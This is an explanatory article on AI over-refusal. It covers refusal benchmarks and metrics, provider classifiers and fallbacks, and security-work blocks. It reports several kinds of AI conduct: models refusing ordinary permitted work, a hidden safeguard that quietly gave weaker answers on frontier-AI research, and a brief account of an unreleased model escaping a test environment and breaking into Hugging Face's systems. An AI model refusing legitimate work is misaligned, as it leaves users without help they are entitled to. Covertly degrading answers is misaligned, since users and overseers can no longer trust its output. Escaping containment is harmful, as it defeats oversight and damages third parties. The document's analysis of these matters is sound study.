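Some of the "harmless" prompts are also doubtful. In one, the user asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", apparently to make skin images support a false account of a mole or melanoma. Fifteen models refused, which seems reasonable. Human reviewers checked a sample of the original harmful prompts and their categories, but the rewritten prompts count as harmless only because moderation models voted that they were. Grok-4 classified some of the hard prompts as malicious. The benchmark is more convincing as a comparison of how models treat borderline requests than as a measure of how often they refuse ordinary patients.

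### When the model does not know

A model may also decline to answer because it is unsure of the facts. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. On tests for hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often, which Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes as giving more informative answers at the risk of more hallucination.

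Which is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be with a pesticide dose, the threshold rises to 90 percent. If a test gives credit for correct answers but doesn't penalize wrong ones, c is 0 and the model should always guess.

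Suppose two hypothetical models each get 100 questions. The cautious one declines 70, gets 20 right and 10 wrong. The bolder one declines 5, gets 40 right and 55 wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the cautious model scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.44 points, even though the bolder model gives twice as many correct answers. A quiz app and a pharmacy could reasonably choose different models based on the same results. Knowing only that one model declined 70 percent of the questions would not help either of them choose.

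The 2025 results cover models that both companies have since replaced. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in more recent tests on conversations where ChatGPT users had reported factual errors. A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by answering less, so the lower error rate doesn't show how the trade-off between answering more and making fewer errors has changed.

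Another OpenAI test covers a caveat that the user needs. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is not working, and OpenAI counts how often the final answer fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. If a developer tells the model to drop all caveats, it could drop this one too.

### Answering when a question was due

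Models also give substantive answers when they should have asked a question, refused or deferred, which Gupta calls over-compliance in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*. Gupta tested this with 400 defective prompts that lacked necessary information or were ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, answered each prompt under two sets of developer instructions. A rule-based program sorted the 3,200 responses into nine categories.

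The over-compliance rate ranged from 58.0 to 98.8 percent across models. One of the two sets of instructions asked for clarification where needed, but only GPT-4.1-mini over-complied less with it. So a developer who adds "ask if anything is unclear" should check that it has any effect. The rate depends partly on how over-compliance is defined, since a model that states a reasonable assumption and then answers may be doing what the user wants. Gupta later repeated the analysis with a broad and a strict definition and still found over-compliance pervasive.

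The original run also made Claude Haiku 4.5 appear to have the opposite fault, because the test sent the prompts one after another in the same conversation. The model produced a long run of refusals on the ambiguous prompts, which none of the other models did. Gupta traced this pattern to the shared conversation by giving each prompt its own session and repeating the test three times. Each refusal probably made another more likely because it became part of the input for the next prompt. A shop that sends a customer's whole chat history with every request could have the same problem after a single refusal.

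## Measuring unwarranted refusals

The long run of refusals in Gupta's first experiment came from the way the test sent its prompts. Other published refusal rates also depend on test design, so two tests can give very different rates for the same model. The prompts have a large effect, but the judge that labels the answers and the measure that summarises them can also change which model looks best.

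### How a test works

A typical test sends a model harmless prompts that look harmful and counts how many it refuses. The test also needs harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, set the pattern for measuring unwarranted refusals. It has 250 harmless prompts, written by hand, with 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in killing a Python process. Others ask about historical events, definitions or the private lives of fictional characters. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts with similar wording. In the original study, two people and GPT-4 labelled the models' answers.

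A test with only 250 harmless prompts can easily miss rare failures. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, therefore uses about 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and deception, alongside 655 toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused one of the harmless prompts, in which a user asks for help with a website for debatable content and free speech. Nobody can check every prompt in such a large set by hand, so some of the "harmless" prompts may not be harmless.

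A judge then has to decide which answers are refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a public demonstration version of the test, which searches the answers for typical refusal phrases. This takes little computation and always gives the same result. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase search with a panel of three AI judges on 150 biology prompts. The two methods agreed in 97.3 percent of cases, and in the other four the phrase search had missed a hedged refusal.

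### Three measures

The over-refusal rate (ORR) and the harmful compliance rate (HCR) each cover one kind of error:

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused}}{\text{all harmless prompts}} \qquad \text{HCR} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}$$

Youden's J combines refusals of both kinds of prompt in one number. It comes from medicine, where it summarises how well a diagnostic test separates sick people from healthy ones:

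$$J = \frac{\text{harmful prompts refused}}{\text{all harmful prompts}} - \text{ORR}$$

J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. It is 0 for a model that refuses everything or refuses nothing, and negative for a model that refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

A model can also respond to a harmful prompt without refusing or doing harm, for example by correcting a false premise or offering safety advice. Such an answer doesn't raise the harmful compliance rate, but it lowers J, which counts only refusals. J can therefore understate the quality of models with safe-completion training, which often give partial answers where older models refused.

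### Do models that refuse more also comply less with harm?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested whether cautious models refuse more of everything. The study covered 21 open-weight models and four prompt sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and collected more than 7 million answers. Two AI judges classified each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

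On OR-Bench, the correlation between the over-refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests. They report over-refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.70 percent, although their appendix lists a few lower rates, down to 0.04 percent for Mistral-7B.

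| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

However, the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that does badly on both measures. Its over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the rates in the appendix is about −0.40. With only 20 models left, that could still be due to chance, but it looks more like a moderate trade-off than two unrelated faults.

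Other tests also point to a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. According to Weidener and colleagues, Cui's team tested 32 models on OR-Bench and found that safer models tended to over-refuse more. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of risks to national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, at 78 out of 100, and the lowest over-refusal score, at 0.06. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14 but the highest over-refusal score, at 21.8.

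Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, which is evidence that the trade-off can be avoided. Two larger Qwen-2.5 models did even better, with over-refusal rates below 0.4 percent and no harmful compliance on OR-Bench. Cautious models may generally tend to over-refuse, but a developer can't infer one rate from the other.

Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal behaviour is stable within a family of models. The evidence for this is weaker, because refusal rates on OR-Bench vary widely among Llama models. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B 3.67 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 0.26 percent.

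### When the test or the judge changes

Airavata had the highest refusal rate on OR-Bench but refused only 1.56 percent of prompts on XSTest. Teuken-7B, a European model, refused more on XSTest (11.11 percent) than on OR-Bench (4.62 percent). The XSTest figures appear to be shares of all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless ones, so the true rates may be almost twice as high. Even then, Airavata's rate would be far lower on XSTest than on OR-Bench.

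The over-refusal rates from the two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, had a correlation of 0.990 across models, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11 percent of harmful prompts according to the Llama judge and 1.12 percent according to the Qwen judge. The judges' ratings differed mainly on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, so one judge may rate a model that hedges a lot as safe while another rates it as unsafe.

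One of the researchers then read 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers can't both be right, because a person can agree with only one of two conflicting labels. The paper's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to read. The check is therefore little help in deciding which judge to trust.

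### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

An average can also hide over-refusal that affects some customers more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas tested for this with ToxiGen, a large set of machine-generated statements about 13 groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.32 percent of those about Jewish people and 11.52 percent of those about Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

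Comparisons between groups can mislead if the test contains more toxic prompts about one group than about another. To correct for this, the researchers calculated what the refusal rate for each group C would be if its prompts had the same mix of toxic and harmless as the whole test:

$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal} \mid C) = \sum_{t} P(\text{refusal} \mid C, t)\, P(t)$$

Here t is either "harmless" or "toxic", and P(t) is the share of all prompts that are of type t. For Llama-3-8B, the correction changed no group's rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The figures above for Jewish and Latino prompts don't need the correction because they cover only harmless prompts.

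Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. That finding rests mainly on Airavata, which complied with 8.99 percent of the toxic prompts about mental disability, a higher rate than for any other group. Most of the other models don't show the pattern. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, complied with 0.05 percent of the toxic prompts about mental disability and 0.59 percent of those about Jewish people.

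### Refusals in biology

General tests contain few of the specialised requests that a scientist might send. Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench for biology, with 141 prompts about designing and studying proteins. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they have don't support an answer.)

The prompts come in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group describe the same kind of task but use different proteins. In one group, the task is to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents. The researchers call these three levels benign, borderline and dual-use. If a model refuses only the dual-use request, the protein is probably the reason.

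In May 2026, they sent each prompt five times to 19 models, with developer instructions to act as a computational biology assistant and answer as fully as possible. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J with dual-use prompts | J with clearly harmful prompts |
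|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

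J has two versions, which differ in the prompts they assume a model should refuse. The main version uses the dual-use prompts, which describe legitimate research, such as work on a drug that blocks a toxin, so it rewards a model for refusing some scientists. The other version uses 15 separate prompts that explicitly ask for help making something more harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks eighth of the 19 models on the main version and second on the other. It refused 96 percent of the clearly harmful prompts but answered most of the dual-use ones at least in part.

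The second version seems more useful for studying over-refusal, since almost everyone would agree that a model should refuse those 15 prompts. But the sample is small, and outsiders can't check the prompts because the researchers keep them private for safety reasons. Whichever version is used, the overall refusal rate is a poor guide to over-refusal. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, yet barely distinguished harmless prompts from dangerous ones.

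The three versions of Claude Opus show that a stricter model can be worse by both measures. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused more than three-quarters. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so the added refusals brought no visible gain in safety on this test. The leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* shows the later Opus 4.8 refusing 57 percent of the benign prompts, although two of the three judges had changed by then. Anthropic has since released newer models.

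Refusal rates also depended on the kind of task. For harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme, a difference that a simple list of dangerous organisms can't explain.

Refusal rates in system cards can differ greatly from benchmark results. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 8.3 percent of harmless biology prompts, compared with 57.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in RefusalBench. OpenAI used different prompts and tested the model alone, while RefusalBench tested what came back through an API. A protein-design laboratory can't use either figure to predict how often its own requests will fail.

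### The model or the access path

Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with Anthropic's API as with the other providers', after adjusting for the task and the level of risk. Odds are the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of no refusal, so this doesn't mean 21 times as many refusals. On benign prompts, the Claude models refused 43.8 percent and the others 12.9 percent, an odds ratio of about 5. On borderline prompts, the rates were 93.1 and 16.5 percent. The figure of 21 therefore combines over-refusal with refusals that some people would defend.

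The estimate has two confidence intervals. The first, from 14.58 to 30.34, accounts for similarity between answers to the same prompt. The second, from 5.70 to 77.55, accounts for similarity between answers from the same model. The second is more realistic because the comparison includes only four Claude models, however many questions each one answered. Even at 5.70, the difference between the providers is large.

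The researchers attribute Claude's refusals to the access path, which includes the model and any filters or added text. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of 2,223 Claude refusals (99.8 percent) had the same reason code, "safety policy". They take this to mean that a few standard refusals covered many different prompts. But their software assigned that code without consulting the judges whenever the API returned a marker for filtered content, so the 99.8 percent partly reflects this coding rule.

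The filter markers are better evidence. In a follow-up experiment with five models, the overwhelming majority of Claude's refusals came back as filtered content, not as text from the model. However, the paper is inconsistent about the source of the markers, attributing them in different places to Anthropic's API, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers.

The follow-up also varied the developer instructions on 36 of the prompts. When the instructions said to refuse when in doubt, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from almost zero to 86.7 percent and Mistral Large 3's to 35.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate stayed at 80.6 percent. It already refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, so only its rate on benign prompts could have risen, and that stayed at 41.7 percent. One would expect this if something outside the model made most of the decisions.

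Sonnet's results did depend partly on the instructions, however. When the instructions described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work, refusals of benign prompts rose to 61.7 percent. A developer might well add such a description to prevent refusals. If a filter was responsible, it apparently took the developer's text into account and blocked more benign prompts as a result.

### Help with a hedge

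A count of refusals misses what Weidener and colleagues call "hedge-but-help", in which a model acknowledges a risk or limits its answer but still provides part of what the user asked for. They classify a model as hedge-but-help if it refuses fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answers at least 10 percent. Nine of the 18 most advanced models met both criteria.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly answered 64.3 percent of the dual-use prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused none of them outright and partly answered 36.2 percent. Its refusal rate is almost the same as Amazon Nova Pro's, but a scientist using both models would notice a difference, because Nova Pro gave full answers 96.2 percent of the time.

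It isn't clear how many of these hedges have to do with safety. Only 32.4 percent of the partial answers from the nine models cited safety policy, dual use or biosecurity as a reason. The rest may have been hedged because of missing information or doubts about the model's abilities. The study also didn't assess whether the partial answers contained enough detail to be dangerous, so "hedge-but-help" could include both sensible compromises and harmful answers with useless disclaimers.

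### One score for safety

Companies choosing between models often want a single ranking. In December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that covers 56 models (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench with a test of computer-security requests, another public safety test, and the firm's own test of whether refusals withstand common jailbreaks.

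The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. It gives more weight to the first share because the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. Suppose the score were a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one-third on answering harmless ones. If Model A refused 99 percent of harmful requests and answered 70 percent of harmless ones, it would score 89.3. If Model B refused 85 percent and answered 99 percent, it would score almost the same, 89.7. Youden's J, which weights both shares equally, would be 0.69 for Model A and 0.84 for Model B.

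A bank worried about misuse might accept Model A's unwarranted refusals. The garden-supply shop would do better to look at the compliance rate separately, because Model A refuses almost a third of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The index leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as data privacy. This makes the labels more reliable, since few people will argue about whether a request for help with a chemical weapon is harmful. But some of the most common disputes about over-refusal arise in the omitted areas, and a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles requests there.

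Artificial Analysis sends requests for proprietary models to the provider's own API and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. A proprietary model's result can therefore include blocks by the API as well as refusals by the model, and the firm looks at the two separately. For an open-weight model, every refusal comes from the model. A company that buys access to an open-weight model from a host with its own filters may get more refusals than the index shows.

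### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even a low over-refusal rate can produce many more unwarranted refusals than warranted ones, because harmful requests are rare in most applications. Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The model refuses 99 of the harmful requests and 1,998 (2 percent) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 2,097 refusals, or 4.7 percent, are warranted.

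In general, the share of refusals that are warranted is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, h is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and f is the over-refusal rate. In the example, these are 0.001, 0.99 and 0.02. If a test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, π would be 0.5 and the same model would be right in 98 percent of its refusals. Its J would be 0.97 in both cases. For even half of the refusals in the application to be warranted, the over-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

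This calculation assumes that the model refuses 2 percent of all harmless requests. But a rate from OR-Bench or XSTest applies to requests that look harmful, and most questions from customers don't. Suppose only 1 in 100 harmless requests looks harmful, and the model refuses 2 percent of those and none of the others. It would then refuse about 20 harmless requests instead of 1,998, and 83 percent of its refusals would be warranted. So the same test result could mean that nearly all refusals are mistakes or that few are, depending on how many harmless requests look harmful.

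### Test prompts and real traffic

Ordinary text can cause refusals too. Al Hasan and Biswas also used BOLD, a set of 7,201 harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles about people and groups. Llama-2-7B refused 8.87 percent of them, almost as high a rate as on OR-Bench, while Qwen-2.5-72B refused 0.01 percent. But BOLD prompts are the beginnings of sentences, so a chat model may refuse some of them because it's unclear what the user wants.

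These tests also mostly lack other features of real traffic, such as long conversations, detailed developer instructions and messages in languages other than English. All four test sets in the audit are in English. A greenhouse owner's question about ants, asked in Spanish after ten messages about a late delivery, is quite different from an XSTest prompt.

Tests also become less informative as they age. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists results for 81 models on the test by Röttger and colleagues and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The prompts have been public since 2023, so developers can train on them directly, as the Huawei team did with contrastive refinement. A model may then learn to answer the question about the Python process without getting better at similar questions.

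If a model refuses none of 250 fresh, harmless prompts, its true over-refusal rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless requests without a refusal. For the shop, a random sample of its own customers' questions would be a better source of these requests than any public test.

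## Safeguards that act outside the trained model

The shop could estimate how often requests fail by testing a sample of its customers' questions, but some of the failures may have nothing to do with the model's training. In RefusalBench, most of Claude's refusals came back as filtered content instead of text from the model. A provider can add or change this kind of safeguard without retraining the model. The safeguard may block a request, pass it to another model, or let the model answer with an altered prompt or altered internal activity.

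### Blocking a request

A provider's classifier has to check every request, so providers want it to use little compute. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the probe runs on every request and passes anything suspicious on for a second check. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them presumably adds little compute, and the slower second check runs only on flagged requests.

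When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic's API returns a stop reason marking the refusal, the policy area, such as "cyber", and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to write code that depends on it, because the wording can change. The policy area is more useful to a program. If a question about rat poison triggered a biology classifier, the garden shop's software could pass that customer to an employee, while a "cyber" block might go to the programmer.

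### Passing it to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless question was flagged still got an answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

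According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the consumer apps switch models automatically and tell the user which one answered. The API blocks the request by default. Developers can write code to retry it elsewhere or opt in to an automatic fallback, which the response records. If the fallback model is overloaded, or the developer has reached the usage limit for it, Anthropic returns a refusal that names a model to try directly. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

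Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as fallbacks for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5 as the fallback for Sonnet 5.5. The small Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback. A retry can also cost extra, because the new model has to process the whole prompt, including long instructions that the first model had stored in its cache. Anthropic offers a credit towards this cost, but not for batch jobs or for Haiku 5.5, so the shop would pay the full extra cost of retries in its overnight review-sorting job.

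A fallback of this kind helps only with refusals by a classifier, not with refusals the model writes itself. The testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports fallbacks, and its documentation describes the same limit.

How often fallbacks occur depends heavily on the work. More than 95 percent of Fable sessions had no fallback, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts hit a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88.0 percent for Claude Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards, and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8 alone.

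If Fable did as well as Mythos whenever no classifier intervened, the attempts with a fallback must have scored about 18 points lower than Mythos would have on them, much more than the overall gap of 5.3 points between Mythos and Opus. Perhaps the flagged tasks were especially hard for Opus, or changing models in the middle of a task itself lowers the score. With so few tasks, some of the difference could also be chance.

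### Altering the prompt or the model's activity

A provider can also let the model answer but make the answer less useful. The simplest way is to change or add to the prompt, which a provider can also do for harmless reasons. Another is a steering vector, which shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction, as Arditi and colleagues did in their work on refusal. A third is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters that the provider can switch on for only some requests.

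Any of these safeguards can act without any indication in the response. The developer may get an ordinary answer and stop reason, so the application has no signal that it should retry, warn the user or try another model.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The first version of Fable 5 used this approach for one subject, the development of the most advanced ("frontier") language models. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. It has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard covered requests about topics such as the systems that prepare training data, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness on these requests "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient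 fine-tuning". Fable would not fall back to another model, and the user would not see the intervention.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average number of requests, around 30 percent of their requests would have been affected. They probably sent far more than average, which would make the share smaller, but the 0.03 percent figure is still a poor guide to what a company that trains models would have experienced.

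Anthropic gave several reasons for restricting this work. In the system card, it expressed concern about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke the company's terms of service, and the safeguard would enforce that rule against those most willing to ignore it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson also cited national security. The US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

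Anthropic hid the safeguard so that it could launch sooner with very few false positives, according to a company statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly.

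Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called it "appalling" to lose access underhandedly to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, argued that the "secret sabotage" supported the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that conflicts with Anthropic's goals.

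On June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The system card's changelog lists the replacement under June 11, two days after the launch. In the apps, flagged requests now fell back to an Opus model with a notice to the user, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. On the API, the developer got a refusal with a reason.

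Lambert's essay in Interconnects explains why developers care whether a safeguard is visible. He found the cybersecurity and biology filters sensitive and potentially frustrating, but consistent and within Anthropic's rights, because users know when they have triggered one. He asked why Anthropic could not treat AI research the same way. If a university team asks why its training run keeps failing and the model openly refuses to answer, the team can ask another model or a colleague. If the model gives a deliberately weak answer instead, the team may spend a week following it, or abandon a sound method that seems not to work.

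The hidden safeguard also affected people whose requests never triggered it. Models give poor advice for many ordinary reasons, so developers could not tell whether a poor answer was a mistake or was caused by the safeguard.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious, because a visible safeguard may have to block more harmless requests to be as effective as a hidden one. The company warned after the change that users might see more false positives. But developers can deal with visible false positives more easily than hidden ones. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 30 of a developer's 10,000 requests, while a hidden one weakens the answers to only three. The developer can find the 30 in its records and send them elsewhere. To find the three, it would have to check all 10,000 answers, and even then it might not recognise them.

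The system card also reports that early prototypes of the safeguard, which alters the model while it runs, caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. They also caused signs of apparent distress, which Anthropic monitored as a possible welfare concern. The launched version did not increase those signs, but the prototypes suggest that a provider may not be able to weaken a model in one area without side effects.

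The reversal did not satisfy critics who objected to the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. This is a good argument against the claim that the restriction slows AI development overall, but a weaker one against Anthropic's claim that rivals may have worse safeguards. That claim depends on how much one trusts Anthropic's own safeguards.

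### Blocked security work

The dispute has since centred on computer security, where the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". The company is trying to reduce false positives in secure coding.

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026) describes a request to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The settings concerned scripts that Git runs automatically. Claude Code replied with an error message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), the policy in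 force since November 12 makes clear that a block does not in itself mean a violation, and it expressly allows people to do security research on their own systems.

A week after that policy took effect, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) gave an angrier account. A senior product engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in one of his projects. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the problem, helped fix it and checked the result. This is one person's experience, and the post doesn't say which Claude model he used. But according to KIberblick, the post received more than 500 points on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

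The first block looks like a mistake under Anthropic's own rules, because the company's help pages list finding vulnerabilities in a user's own source code and patching known issues as things its general models can do. The engineer also complained that Claude would not help him find out whether published attack code could be adapted for use against his services. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt this kind of work, so his second complaint is about the policy itself.

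For security teams, a delay can be worse than a weak answer. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Talos, Cisco's security research group, uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate work. His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, delayed the company's response.

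Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting them is its business. Bianco doubts that most organisations could do the same in an emergency. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse, and either have a fallback ready or use a model that doesn't refuse. He calls this operational sovereignty, meaning that the organisation decides what its AI may do. He argues that attackers already have that freedom because they can choose a model with few restrictions.

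### Verified access

A classifier can't verify who sent a request. Anthropic therefore checks the identity and work of security professionals and relaxes the safeguards for those it approves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
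| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must have government-issued photo identification and may need to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic also requires data retention so it can monitor for misuse. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the codes that identify a developer's software to the provider.

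The engineer objected to most of this, including the wait, the identity check and the loss of any exemption from data retention. Anthropic's terms are somewhat milder than he suggests, because organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it in the programme for internal use. Anthropic has also shortened its target response time, which was seven business days in an October version of the help page. Even two days may be too long for a business under attack.

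Anthropic warns that allowed work may still be refused after approval, and some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level. The programme doesn't affect safeguards in other fields, such as biology. Anthropic may turn down organisations that it can't verify or whose legal environment might let someone compel access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

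For companies that build products on the API, the main limitation is that approval for relaxed safeguards covers only security work on their own systems. A consultancy whose staff use Claude for a client needs separate approval, and so does a company that sells a defensive tool in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products whose customers can write their own prompts, such as a security chatbot.

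### The case for strict safeguards

Wrongly allowing a request could do great damage. In announcing its programme to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) noted that state-sponsored attackers have spent years gaining footholds in such systems so they can disrupt them. Defenders are often short of staff and money, while finding new vulnerabilities has become easier than ever. A model that helped everyone equally might help attackers first, because they need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed.

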